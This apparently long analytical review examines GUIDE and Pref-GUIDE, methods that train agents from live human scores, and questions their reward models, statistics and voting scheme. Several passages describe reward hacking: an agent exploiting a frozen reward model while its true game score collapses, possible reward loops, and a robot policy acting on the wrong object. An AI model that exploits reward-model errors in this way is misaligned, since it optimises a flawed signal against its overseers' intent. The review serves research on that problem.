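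In both mazes, the agent chooses a place and a simple planning program moves it there. The hider follows fixed rules, avoiding obstacles and running away when the seeker is close enough and in view.

Zhang and colleagues describe ten minutes with the trainer and ten without for every game, but Ji and Chen, working from the same recordings, report only five minutes of scores for Bowling. The researchers tested each agent on 100 new attempts every two minutes in the mazes, but on a single game every minute in Bowling, which is a much noisier measure.

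### Results

Zhang and colleagues mainly compare GUIDE with DDPG trained on the environment reward alone. They also built a stronger version of Deep TAMER. The original compares the predicted scores of a few possible actions, which doesn't work when an action can be any point in a maze, so they added a second network that learns to output the action with the highest predicted score. For the mazes, they also added an expert-designed reward for exploring while the target is hidden and approaching it once it is visible. This reward has no delay or random error, so they treat it as an upper bound.

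| GUIDE compared with | Bowling | The two mazes |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG without human help | slightly better | up to 30 points more success |
| Strengthened Deep TAMER | about the same | up to 50 points more success, or up to 40 on average over all 50 trainers |
| DDPG with the expert-designed reward | not tested | worse, but closer for trainers who did well on cognitive tests |

The paper's "30 percent" seems to mean percentage points, since the paper gives the average over all 50 trainers in points. Duke University's announcement, *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (Pratt School of Engineering, 2024), describes the 30% as a gain over other methods that use human guidance, but the paper reports it as a gain over the same algorithm without a human.

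The advantage over Deep TAMER is larger, but its cause is less clear. Deep TAMER learned only from the trainer's scores, while GUIDE also received the environment reward. Trainers gave Deep TAMER separate positive or negative scores instead of hovering. Deep TAMER also considers only the next score, whereas GUIDE has a discount factor of 0.99. Any of these differences, or the delay settings, could have helped GUIDE. A version of GUIDE with two keys in place of the mouse would have tested the effect of hovering by itself.

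In both mazes, a larger share of trainers got their agents to a given success rate with GUIDE than with Deep TAMER. In Bowling, the shares were similar.

### Six cognitive tests

Before the training sessions, Zhang and colleagues gave each person six short tests, with six attempts at each.

| Test | Task |
|---|---|
| Eye alignment | line up a ball with a target across the screen in five seconds |
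| Reflex | click as soon as the screen turns from yellow to green |
| Theory of behaviour | watch a ball move for five seconds, then predict where it will be one second later |
| Mental rotation | find the one piece out of three that can't be rotated to match a target |
| Mental fitting | find the one piece out of three that fits a target |
| Spatial mapping | watch a video of an agent in a maze, then pick out the maze from three similar ones |

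The 15 people with the best overall test results trained better agents than the group as a whole. They took the tests before training, so luck during training couldn't influence who was in the top 15. In Knox and Stone's comparison of good and bad trainers in Mountain Car, such luck could have influenced who counted as a good trainer.

Zhang and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 7.522 between test ranking and agent performance, with a p-value of 0.001. This must be a mistake, since a Pearson correlation can't exceed 1. A misplaced decimal point is an unlikely explanation, because a correlation of 0.75 among 50 people would have a p-value below one in a billion. If the p-value is right and the calculation included all 50 people, the correlation was about 0.45, and test ranking would account for about a fifth of the variation in performance. The printed number may be the slope of a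 fitted line, which can take any value.

Mental rotation and mental fitting were the best predictors of overall results. In *CREW*, Zhang and colleagues found that the same two tests correlated significantly with the total score of agents trained by Deep TAMER. Theory of behaviour also predicted success in Find Treasure. They had to leave out spatial mapping because nearly everyone did equally well on it. Six tests, three games and a total score give up to 24 correlations. About one of these would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so a single significant correlation is weak evidence by itself.

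Duke's announcement says that abilities such as spatial reasoning "significantly influenced" how well people guided the agent, and suggests training these abilities, but the experiment doesn't establish that influence. People who were more attentive or tried harder might do better at both the tests and the scoring, in which case practising spatial reasoning wouldn't make anyone a better trainer. It would help to know what the top 15 did differently with the mouse, such as whether they reacted sooner or gave steadier scores.

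### What improved the agent after the trainer left

Human scores seem to help during the first ten minutes. In Find Treasure, agents with the top 15 trainers uncovered the maze faster than unaided agents after only two minutes of scoring. Later in training, the two groups explored at similar rates. Zhang and colleagues also report that GUIDE matched the unaided agents' performance in half the training time, or ten minutes instead of 20. This advantage could have come entirely from the trainer, since the network had not yet taken over.

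After minute ten, the agent can learn from the network's predicted scores and from the environment reward, which is still 10 for finding the treasure. An agent that the trainer has taught to explore finds the treasure more often, so it gets more of the environment reward. GUIDE could therefore keep its lead over the unaided agent even if its reward model were useless.

The third is the trainer's old scores. DDPG stores past steps with their rewards and learns from them repeatedly. Ji and Chen mention this store among the data saved when the trainer left, so the agent can probably keep learning from those scores for some time afterwards.

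A direct test of the reward model would copy each agent at minute ten and continue training it both with and without the predicted scores. Any difference would come from the reward model. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test. Ji and Chen continued training the saved agents with a different kind of reward model and got different results, so the choice of model matters. But the agents in their comparison without human scores had learned from environment reward alone from the start, so it doesn't show whether GUIDE's network was better than using no reward model.

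### Does the reward model generalise?

Zhang and colleagues write that their model "generalizes to unseen trajectories", meaning runs that were not in its training data. They support this with predictions for two short clips from such runs. The predicted scores lie between −0.41 and −0.27 in the first clip and between +0.17 and +0.28 in the second, where the agent reaches its target. The expert-designed reward is mostly negative in the first clip and entirely positive in the second, so it ranks the two clips in the same order as the model's predictions.

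However, the predictions hardly change within a clip, spanning 0.14 in the first and 0.11 in the second. In one of the clips that a person scored, four consecutive steps received scores ranging from −0.61 to +0.61. The model may have learned to distinguish good stretches of play from bad ones without learning which steps made them good or bad. Regression often produces such flat predictions when the scores are noisy, because predicting close to the average keeps the squared error low. Eight predictions chosen by the researchers are too few to tell whether the model's predictions are usually this flat.

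The two unseen clips have no human scores, so the comparison is with the expert-designed reward, which may differ from what a trainer would have given. In one step of the losing clip, that reward is +1.05, above the highest score a trainer can give.

The paper also doesn't report the model's error. Zhang and colleagues must have calculated it, because they used the error on the held-out fifth of the runs to decide when to stop fitting the network. That error would have been slightly lower than the error on new runs, since the held-out runs had helped choose the network. Readers could still have compared it with the error of a model that always predicts the trainer's average score. If the two were close, the network would have learned very little about individual steps.

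Even a low error on those runs would be weak evidence that the network can score the agent's later behaviour accurately, because the runs come from the same ten minutes as the rest. To test this, the researchers could bring the trainer back at minute 20 for a few minutes and compare the new scores with the network's predictions.

### Endless loops and the price of a step

With a discount factor of 0.99, GUIDE could in principle produce positive reward cycles, in which an agent gets more reward by walking in circles than by finishing. In the mazes, the step penalty prevents this. Zhang and colleagues' formula adds the human scores to the environment reward without scaling them, and their examples show scores of up to +0.65 beside an environment reward of −1.00. The highest possible score is 1, so the total reward for a step can be above 0 only when the agent reaches the target.

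Wandering could still bring an agent more reward than reaching the treasure, but only if the trainer scored moves almost backwards. For example, six steps towards the treasure at −1 each would total 12 less than six steps of wandering at +1 each, and the treasure is worth less than 12.

Generous scores have a milder side effect: they reduce the penalty for taking longer. With the environment reward alone, an agent that finds the treasure on its tenth step earns a discounted total 9.6 points higher than one that finds it on its twentieth. If the trainer gives +0.8 for every step before the treasure, the net penalty per step is only 0.2 and the faster agent's lead shrinks to 2.6 points, so the agent has less to gain from learning the faster route.

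After the trainer leaves, this protection also depends on the network's predictions staying at or below 1. The trainer can't move the mouse past the end of the scale, but Zhang and colleagues don't mention a similar limit on the network. If it predicted 1.2 for some unfamiliar place, every step there would give a net reward of 0.2, and the agent could keep collecting reward by going in circles. In Bowling, the agent can't prolong the game to collect more praise, because every game has ten rolls.

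The mazes are therefore an easy test, because they provide an environment reward. Someone training a robot to tidy a room may not have one, and if GUIDE's scores were the only reward, the loops would return.

### A frozen model and a changing agent

Like TAMER, GUIDE assumes that the trainer's scores follow a fixed function H(s, a), although Zhang and colleagues write in the same paper that people's criteria often change during training. After the trainer leaves, the reward model keeps scoring by the same standard, even if the agent keeps improving.

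The agent also reaches new situations as its policy improves, and the network learned only from what an early policy did. Suppose the agent spends most of its first ten minutes near its starting point, and the trainer gives +0.6 whenever it enters an unexplored part of the maze. Later the agent explores well, and often has the treasure in view while other parts of the maze are still unexplored. A trainer would now criticise a detour into those parts, but the network was trained on few such moments and may still predict +0.6.

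In Find Treasure this mistake is probably harmless. An agent that takes a two-step detour earns 1.2 in predicted scores, but loses 2 in step penalties and about 0.2 because it reaches the treasure later, a net loss of about 1. Without the step penalty it would gain about 1. The environment reward can therefore hide errors in the reward model that would ruin the agent's behaviour in a task with no environment reward.

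*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explains why a reward model has to be accurate in situations the agent has never visited. The model's predictions there should draw the agent towards good behaviour it hasn't tried and away from bad behaviour. But machine learning models usually give meaningful predictions only for inputs similar to their training data. If the agent finds a situation where the predicted reward is too high, training will make it go there more often.

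Leike and colleagues illustrate this with an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. During training, the model's predicted reward rose while the agent's actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues conclude that people should keep giving feedback while the agent learns. A person who is still watching can see the agent exploiting a mistake in the reward model and give it a low score, and the new scores cover the agent's current behavior.

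GUIDE tested its reward model under much easier conditions than the Atari experiment did. The Atari agent learned only from the frozen model, while GUIDE's agents also received the environment reward. Ten more minutes at two steps a second also gave them only about 1,200 steps to find a flaw in the model. Ji and Chen's later experiments in the mazes continued for 50 minutes, or about 6,000 steps, five times as many as the trainer had scored. The lack of obvious exploitation after ten minutes therefore doesn't guarantee that a longer run would avoid it.

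In Duke's announcement, Boyuan Chen, who directs the lab that developed GUIDE, defends the automated trainer by arguing that judging whether someone is improving is easier than mastering the task. Many coaches, he says, have led players to championships without having been champions themselves. This is a good argument for using human trainers, and the Deep TAMER agents that beat their own trainers at Bowling support it. It applies less well to GUIDE's network, because a coach keeps watching as the player improves and can change what they ask for, while the network gets no new scores that would let its feedback change in the same way.

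Leike and colleagues note, though, that agents can take weeks to learn an Atari game, far too long for someone to judge every step. They suggest that the agent could help decide when it needs feedback, for example by asking for it when its reward model is uncertain. In GUIDE, the trainer might come back for two minutes whenever the agent began spending time in unfamiliar parts of the game. This would require the network to detect unfamiliar situations, but an ordinary regression network outputs a single number with no indication of how reliable it is.

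### Automated judges in robotics

GUIDE needs a new reward model for every trainer and every game. By late 2026, robotics researchers had developed many reusable models that evaluate a robot's behaviour without a live trainer. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods. These models take images of the robot and a description of the task, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output an evaluation. They are built on foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images, text or both. The survey presents them mainly as replacements for reward formulas that engineers write separately for each task, but they can also score behaviour in place of a live trainer.

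Some only judge whether the robot has succeeded or is about to fail. One of these, RoboReward, grades a finished attempt from 1 to 5. Others estimate how much of the task is complete. ProcVLM first writes out the remaining actions, then gives a number from 0 to 1. Robo-Dopamine compares two moments and scores how far the robot has moved towards or away from its goal, from −1 to 1. Many of the newer models learn from successful and failed attempts at a large number of tasks. These attempts include much more varied behaviour than that of the one beginner GUIDE's network learns from.

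Liang and colleagues tested 27 of these judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. The videos included cases in which a robot moves without achieving anything, puts an object in the wrong place, or completes a step and then undoes it, and cases in which the camera doesn't show what matters. The best models ranked whole attempts well enough to pick out the good ones, but their moment-by-moment scores were less reliable and tended to follow how far into the attempt the robot was more closely than what it had achieved. RoboReward was good at sorting finished attempts but the worst at detecting when a robot had undone its progress. None of the models signalled that the decisive view was missing.

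GUIDE's network has a harder job than a reward model that only chooses the best of ten finished attempts, because GUIDE's agent learns from a score at every step. Liang and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to be more accurate the more strongly a policy optimises against it. Errors that matter little when choosing among finished attempts are ones a policy would learn to exploit over thousands of steps. In CriticHack, an experiment they cite, training a robot's policy against a frozen reward model raised its success rate but also made it act on the wrong object more often.

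## Pref-GUIDE: turning scores into comparisons

Ji and Chen kept GUIDE's period of live scoring and changed only the reward model that replaces the live scores afterwards. GUIDE fits that model by regression, which treats a 0.4 from the first minute and a 0.4 from the ninth as equivalent. Ji and Chen suspected that trainers often mean different things by them. Their method, Pref-GUIDE, compares each score only with others given within a few seconds and turns every comparison into a preference pair. They reused the scores of GUIDE's 50 trainers instead of recruiting new ones, and continued training the agents from the point where the trainers had stopped scoring.

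### Similar clips with different scores

Each score in the recordings belongs to a clip of three consecutive images and the agent's actions. Ji and Chen passed the clips through DINO, a neural network that turns similar pictures into similar lists of numbers. They then drew each trainer's clips as points on a flat map, using t-SNE, which keeps near neighbours together, and coloured each point by its score. If trainers gave similar clips similar scores, the maps would have patches of a single colour. For most of the 50 trainers, the maps had no clear pattern in any of the three games. Ji and Chen also show similar-looking clips that one trainer scored very differently at different times.

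Pref-GUIDE takes this as support for drift, and suggests that people praise an agent for exploring early on but later expect it to head for the goal. The maps do show that the score is hard to predict from the clip alone. They are weaker evidence of drift, because the colours mark scores and not times. A trainer who scored erratically throughout would produce the same speckled map as one who got steadily stricter.

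The clip also shows only a small part of what the trainer saw. At two scores a second, three images cover about a second of play. In the mazes, each image includes the map explored so far, as Zhang and colleagues describe, but it doesn't show whether the agent uncovered that map quickly or spent the last five seconds going back and forth. Suppose two clips show the agent moving left along the same corridor, but in one it is leaving a dead end and in the other it is pacing the corridor for the third time. A trainer with a constant standard would still score them differently.

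A wrong delay could look the same, because it assigns each score to a clip other than the one the trainer meant. A trainer who looks away and leaves the mouse at +0.5 adds more mismatches. DINO could add some too, since a small treasure may hardly change its output even if the trainer is judging only the treasure.

Drift does predict something that purely random errors don't. The further apart in time two similar clips are, the more their scores should differ, and mostly in one direction. With random errors, the differences would be about as large after ten seconds as after eight minutes. The recordings contain the times needed for this test, but Ji and Chen don't report one. (Policy-dependent feedback would pass it as well, because the agent improves over the same minutes.)

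In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, another study from the same laboratory, the repeated idea's average rating rose by 0.44 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but the rise wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). Individual ratings were much less stable than the average. One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could confidently call it a change of opinion. If live scores are similarly inconsistent, much of the speckle on the maps is random error, which comparing neighbouring scores doesn't remove.

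### How drift can reverse a ranking

Suppose scores do drift, and a trainer's early scores are 0.5 too high. Wandering should score 0 and heading for the treasure should score 0.3. The agent mostly wanders at first and mostly heads for the treasure later.

| Behaviour | Early score | Late score | Clips (early, late) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering | 0.5 | 0 | 9, 1 | 0.45 |
| Heading for the treasure | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1, 9 | 0.35 |

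Regression predicts each behavior's average score, so it ranks wandering higher. With these proportions, any shift of more than 0.375 between the periods reverses the order. Comparisons within either period give the correct order (0.8 against 0.5, or 0.3 against 0) because the shift affects both scores equally and cancels out.

The comparisons also have to be local, meaning between clips that are close together in time. If the program compared all ten wandering clips with all ten treasure clips, 81 of the 100 pairs would match an early wandering clip scored 0.5 with a late treasure clip scored 0.3, and all 81 would get the wrong label.

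There is good evidence from another setting that people's comparisons can stay stable while their standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed language models and pick the better one, call it a tie, or reject both as bad. They used 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. From January to August 2024, the share of votes rejecting both answers averaged 17.2% and rose by 1.91 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). People who kept voting became stricter, so the rise didn't come only from newcomers. The comparisons were less stable in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell at first, but few people were voting then.

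Chen and colleagues also found that seeing a strong model in one round didn't make people harsher in the next. This fits the assumption that a trainer's standard hardly changes within a few seconds, but the votes drifted over months, while a GUIDE session lasts minutes.

A more important difference is that Arena voters see two answers side by side and choose between them, while Pref-GUIDE's trainers only give live scores. The program makes the comparisons by subtracting one score from another, and both scores still contain the trainer's momentary errors.

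### From scores to preference pairs

The program takes a window of ten consecutive scores, which covers five seconds. It pairs every clip in the window with every other, making 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and gives each pair a label y:

- y = 1 if the earlier clip has the higher score
- y = 0 if the later clip has the higher score
- y = 0.5, a tie, if the scores differ by less than 5% of the range, which is 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1

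The window then moves forward by one score, and the program repeats the procedure.

Ten minutes of scoring produces about 1,200 scores and nearly 54,000 labelled pairs, but only about 10,750 of those pairs are different. The rest are repeats, because two neighbouring clips appear together in nine windows, while clips nine steps apart appear together in only one. More than half of all the labels compare clips at most a second and a half apart. As in Deep TAMER, the repeats add no human judgements, although Ji and Chen count the reuse of scores as an advantage. One slip of the mouse can also affect 18 different pairs.

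The reward model learns from the pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for the probability that clip A beats clip B:

P = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) )

Here r(A) and r(B) are the predicted rewards of the two clips. If they are 0.8 and 0.3, P is about 62%. Training adjusts the predictions to reduce the loss, summed over all pairs:

loss = −[ y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) ]

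In the example, the loss is 0.47 if the trainer scored A higher, 0.97 if the trainer scored B higher, and 0.72 for a tie. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two predicted rewards are equal, so training on ties moves the predictions closer together.

Ties also change what happens when a trainer stops paying attention. If the trainer leaves the mouse still, regression trains the reward model to predict whatever score the mouse was resting on. Pref-GUIDE trains it to treat the clips from that period as equally good, which may also be wrong but doesn't favour any of them.

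Like R4, the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't determine the zero point, since adding 2 to every prediction leaves P unchanged. In GUIDE's mazes, the fitted model could therefore predict around 2 for ordinary wandering, which would outweigh the step penalty. Ji and Chen's published algorithm has no step that sets the zero point. Their agents still did well, perhaps partly because every attempt ended within 15 seconds.

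### Fifty models and a vote

Local comparisons help with one person's changing standard but not with differences between people. Ji and Chen therefore made two versions of the method. Pref-GUIDE Individual uses one reward model per trainer, fitted to that trainer's pairs. Pref-GUIDE Voting combines the 50 models:

1. Every model predicts the rewards of both clips in a pair.
2. If the predictions differ by less than the tie margin, the model gives each clip half a vote. Otherwise the clip with the higher prediction gets the whole vote.
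3. The earlier clip's share of the 50 votes replaces the pair's original label.
4. A new reward model learns from the relabelled pairs.

Suppose 40 models prefer the earlier clip, six prefer the later one and four produce a tie. Each tie counts as half a vote, so the earlier clip gets 42 of the 50 votes and the new label is 0.84. The loss for this pair is lowest when the earlier clip's predicted reward is higher by log(0.84/0.16), or about 1.66. If the models split 26 to 24, the label is 0.52 and the loss is lowest at a difference of about 0.08. The new model therefore learns larger reward differences when more of the trainers' models agree.

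The half votes may also reduce the influence of erratic trainers. Suppose someone's scores order a certain kind of pair correctly 52% of the time. The best-fitting rewards for that person's model then differ by 0.08, which is within a margin of 0.1, so the model splits its vote. But the protection is slight, because a trainer who is right 55% of the time gets a full vote.

### Better on average, but not for every trainer

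After the trainers stopped giving scores, Ji and Chen trained the agents for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze, and averaged each result over five runs. They compared Pref-GUIDE with GUIDE's regression model, once for the 15 trainers with the best cognitive test results and once for all 50.

| Method | Top 15 trainers | All 50 trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Pref-GUIDE Individual | better than regression in all three games | slightly worse than regression in Find Treasure |
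| Pref-GUIDE Voting | best of the learned reward models in all three games | best of the learned reward models in all three games |

Voting also beat the expert-designed reward in Find Treasure and Hide and Seek. Ji and Chen call the gains over regression significant. However, they show the results as learning curves, without final scores or significance tests, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

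In Find Treasure, individual comparisons did slightly worse than regression across all 50 trainers but better for the top 15, so they must have done clearly worse for the other 35. If the top 15 gained seven percentage points, for instance, the others would have to lose three on average to cancel that gain. A method designed for noisy scores thus seems to have hurt performance for the trainers whose scores were probably noisier.

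This makes sense if much of the noise changes quickly. Subtracting neighbouring scores removes errors that change slowly, such as drift, but adds up errors that change from moment to moment. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two scores has an error of about 0.57. If the true values of two clips differ by 0.3, the worse one then gets the higher score about 30% of the time. The model can average such errors over many pairs, but clips a second apart usually differ little in value, so there is less to learn from each pair. A wrong delay is also a bigger problem here, because it does most harm when the behaviour changes, which is when neighbouring scores are likely to differ.

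It is surprising that beginners' scores beat the expert-designed reward, because Zhang and colleagues had treated that reward as an upper bound. But a formula can be perfectly consistent and still reward the wrong behavior, and a better one may exist.

The voting model also used far more human feedback than the regression models it beat. Each of GUIDE's maze models learned from ten minutes of one person's scoring, while the voting model drew on more than eight hours of scoring from 50 people. Ji and Chen don't report combining GUIDE's 50 regression models in the same way, which would have separated the benefit of comparisons from the benefit of having 50 trainers. Averaging over people may therefore account for most of the gain.

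### Removing one part at a time

Ji and Chen tested the parts of their method with the top 15 trainers. Individual models did noticeably worse when the program compared clips from anywhere in the session instead of only those within the five-second window. They also did worse when the program didn't allow ties and counted even the smallest difference between scores as a preference.

The window result is better evidence of drift than the coloured maps. Comparing clips far apart in time did harm. If all errors were random, it should have helped, because such clips show more varied behaviour and their true values differ more. Something in the scores therefore probably changes slowly over the session. It could be the trainer's standard, the level of agent performance the trainer judges against, or a mood that lasts a minute or two.

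For voting, they tried two alternatives. One used a simple majority, so that a 26-to-24 split became a full preference with a label of 1. The other pooled the data from all 50 trainers and fitted one reward model to it, without a vote. The method with graded votes did better than both in the two mazes, but the pooled model won on Bowling. (Ji and Chen first write that graded votes did better in all three games, then mention this exception.)

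Pooling may help in Bowling because trainers can all judge by the pins, so their labels conflict less. Each trainer also gives only five minutes of scores for the game, which makes each trainer's own model weaker and a larger dataset more valuable. In the mazes, trainers have more reasons to disagree about a step. One may praise a detour into an unexplored corridor that another considers a waste of time, and pooling puts both labels into the same training data.

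Ji and Chen illustrate the models' voting with four pairs from Find Treasure. The vote favoured an agent that explored over one that stalled near the start, and twice favoured an agent that approached a visible treasure over one that moved away. It was nearly even for two agents that explored equally well. These judgements are sensible, but all four pairs were easy, so they provide little evidence of how well the voting works on difficult ones.

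### Who votes in the top-15 condition?

Voting did about as well with the top 15 trainers as with all 50. Ji and Chen conclude that voting makes an agent's performance depend less on the quality of any one person's scores. Whether the result supports that conclusion depends on which trainers voted.

Their algorithm uses all 50 models. If all 50 also voted in the top-15 condition, the two conditions had the same voters and differed mainly in whose agents continued training, so similar results are unsurprising. But in another passage, Ji and Chen describe the reward model as trained on either the top 15 or all 50, which suggests that only 15 models voted in that condition. The paper leaves this unclear. A more direct test would let only the 15 trainers with the lowest test results vote.

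Ji and Chen also counted how much each group contributed to the winning side of the votes.

| Group | Share of trainers | Bowling | Find Treasure | Hide and Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 30% | 30.78% | 29.85% | 30.96% |
| Middle 20 | 40% | 39.22% | 40.38% | 40.08% |
| Bottom 15 | 30% | 30.00% | 29.77% | 28.96% |

Pref-GUIDE interprets this as balanced influence. But every model has one vote per pair, so each group's share of the winning votes has to be close to its share of the models unless the groups differ enormously in how often they match the winning vote. If the top group's models matched it 80% of the time, the middle group's 70% and the bottom group's 60%, the top group would still cast only 34% of the winning votes.

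The actual shares are much closer than that, so the bottom group's models agreed with the majority almost as often as the top group's did. This doesn't fit well with Ji and Chen's explanation that voting dilutes the noise of less consistent trainers while keeping the useful part of everyone's scores. If the bottom group's models were much noisier, they should have disagreed with the majority more often. Perhaps all 50 models make errors of about the same size, and voting helps by averaging them.

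### Behaviours that never share a window

Pairs drawn from a five-second window can compare two behaviours directly only if both occur within those five seconds. Suppose an agent spends its first minute bumping into walls, with the trainer's mouse near −0.8, and its last minute moving well, with the mouse near +0.7. Within each minute the scores barely differ, so almost every pair is a tie. Regression on the scores learns a difference of about 1.5 between the two ways of moving, but the pairs don't show it. The window therefore hides the agent's real improvement along with any drift in the trainer's scoring.

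The model can still learn the order indirectly. If exploring beats bumping into walls in some windows, and heading for the treasure beats exploring in others, the fitted rewards will place heading for the treasure above bumping into walls. But every link in such a chain adds error. With four independent, equally noisy links, the error in the total difference is twice that of a single link.

GUIDE's mazes suit short windows because an attempt lasts 15 seconds at most, so good and bad moments are close together. If a robot sorted laundry badly for ten minutes and then well for the next ten, almost every short window would contain only bad sorting or only good sorting, and the method would have much less difference to compare. A longer window would include more kinds of behaviour but also more drift. Ji and Chen compared their five-second window of ten scores only with no window, so a different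 length may work better even for the mazes.

Pref-GUIDE only ranks the clips in a window against each other, whereas the sliding window that did badly in Yu and colleagues' experiment turned any score below the recent average into a punishment.

### What a majority does to a minority's standard

A vote doesn't measure how strongly each trainer prefers one behaviour to another. Suppose 30 trainers score fast exploration 0.2 higher than careful exploration, and the other 20 score careful exploration 1.0 higher than fast exploration. Careful exploration has the higher average score, by 0.28, but fast exploration wins the vote 30 to 20.

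With a vote, a trainer who swings the mouse from one end of the scale to the other can't outweigh several people who use only the middle. But the vote also ignores how strongly the 20 trainers felt, and they may have had a good reason, such as the risk of damaging a real robot.

Graded labels preserve some information about disagreement. A 30-to-20 vote gives a label of 0.6 and a best-fitting reward difference of about 0.41, much smaller than a nearly unanimous vote would give. The smaller difference can matter when the environment reward favours the other behaviour. If nothing else separates the two, an agent that maximises reward will still explore fast every time, and the minority's preference has no effect on what it does. This is true even of agents that the minority trained, so someone could spend ten minutes teaching an agent to be careful and then have the majority's reward model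 train it to be fast.

In Find Treasure this hardly matters, because everyone wants the agent to find the treasure and the trainers differ mainly in how they judge the steps. People may want different results from a household robot. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) groups users by their feedback and learns representative rewards from their diverse preferences. A robot could then follow the standard of people similar to its owner. The paper's tests of robustness to imperfect feedback used scripted users whose mistakes were random, so they don't show how well the method would group real people who misjudge the same things.

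### Errors that depend on the behaviour

Voting works best when trainers make different mistakes. If each of the 50 models puts a pair in the right order 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But suppose a treasure has just appeared at the edge of the screen in one clip, and most trainers overlook it. If each model is right only 40% of the time for such pairs, the majority will be wrong about 90% of the time, and adding more trainers who overlook the same things would make it wrong even more often.

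In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) studied labelling errors whose probability depends on what the recordings show. They trained simulated robots from preference pairs. A program labelled the pairs correctly and then flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels, either at random or according to one of eight rules. One rule flipped labels for pairs of similar recordings. Another flipped labels for pairs where the reward model predicted nearly equal rewards, on the reasoning that people often find these pairs hard too.

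The robots learned with RIME, a method designed to resist wrong labels. RIME treats a label as correct if it roughly agrees with the reward model's prediction, and can reverse one that strongly disagrees. This works well for random errors if the model is already mostly right. It works less well where the model's predictions are uncertain, because a wrong label there doesn't strongly contradict them.

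With three simulated robots and eight rules, there were 24 comparisons with random errors at each error rate.

| Labels flipped | Cases in which rule-based errors led to worse behaviour than random errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20 of 24 |
| 20% | 11 of 24 |
| 30% | 18 of 24 |
| 40% | 16 of 24 |

For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, flipping 30% of labels at random gave an average return of 473, while flipping the same share among the pairs the model was least sure about gave 182. At 40%, the averages were 309 and 2, respectively. But with the Walker robot and 20% of labels flipped, errors chosen to get past RIME did less harm than random ones, with average returns of 822 and 633. Each average comes from only five runs, which often differed widely, so some of the 24 comparisons at each error rate could easily have had the opposite result.

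Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no special defence against wrong labels. RIME came first in 6% of cases for HalfCheetah, 37% for Walker and 44% for Quadruped, a four-legged robot. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time. RIME's defence therefore seems to have been useless or harmful for HalfCheetah but of some help for the other two.

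Errors between similar recordings matter especially for Pref-GUIDE, because its windows mostly pair clips that look alike. In Li and colleagues' experiment, these errors sometimes did less harm than random ones. With 40% of labels flipped, Walker's return was 360 when the errors fell on similar recordings and 120 when they were random, probably because similar recordings usually deserve similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm. For Quadruped, however, they did more harm than random errors at every error rate. In a maze, confusing two nearly identical steps along a corridor would hardly matter, but confusing the steps just before and just after a treasure comes into view could teach the agent to ignore the treasure.

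Li and colleagues tested only one noise-resistant method and used no human labels, so their results don't show how often people make such errors or how Pref-GUIDE would handle them. *CleanRM* (2026), which deals with feedback on language models, makes the related point that the error rate varies from one example to the next. People tend to agree when an instruction contains something they can check, such as the time of a meeting. Standard methods for correcting labels, however, generally assume the same error rate for every example. *CleanRM* studies how a small number of clean labels can help.

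The same approach could work for live scores. After a session, a few trainers could replay some pairs of clips slowly, as often as they liked, and choose the better clip in each pair. If the 50 models had voted against their choices on many pairs of one kind, such as those with a treasure at the edge of the screen, the disagreement would reveal an error that the trainers shared, which the vote alone can't detect.
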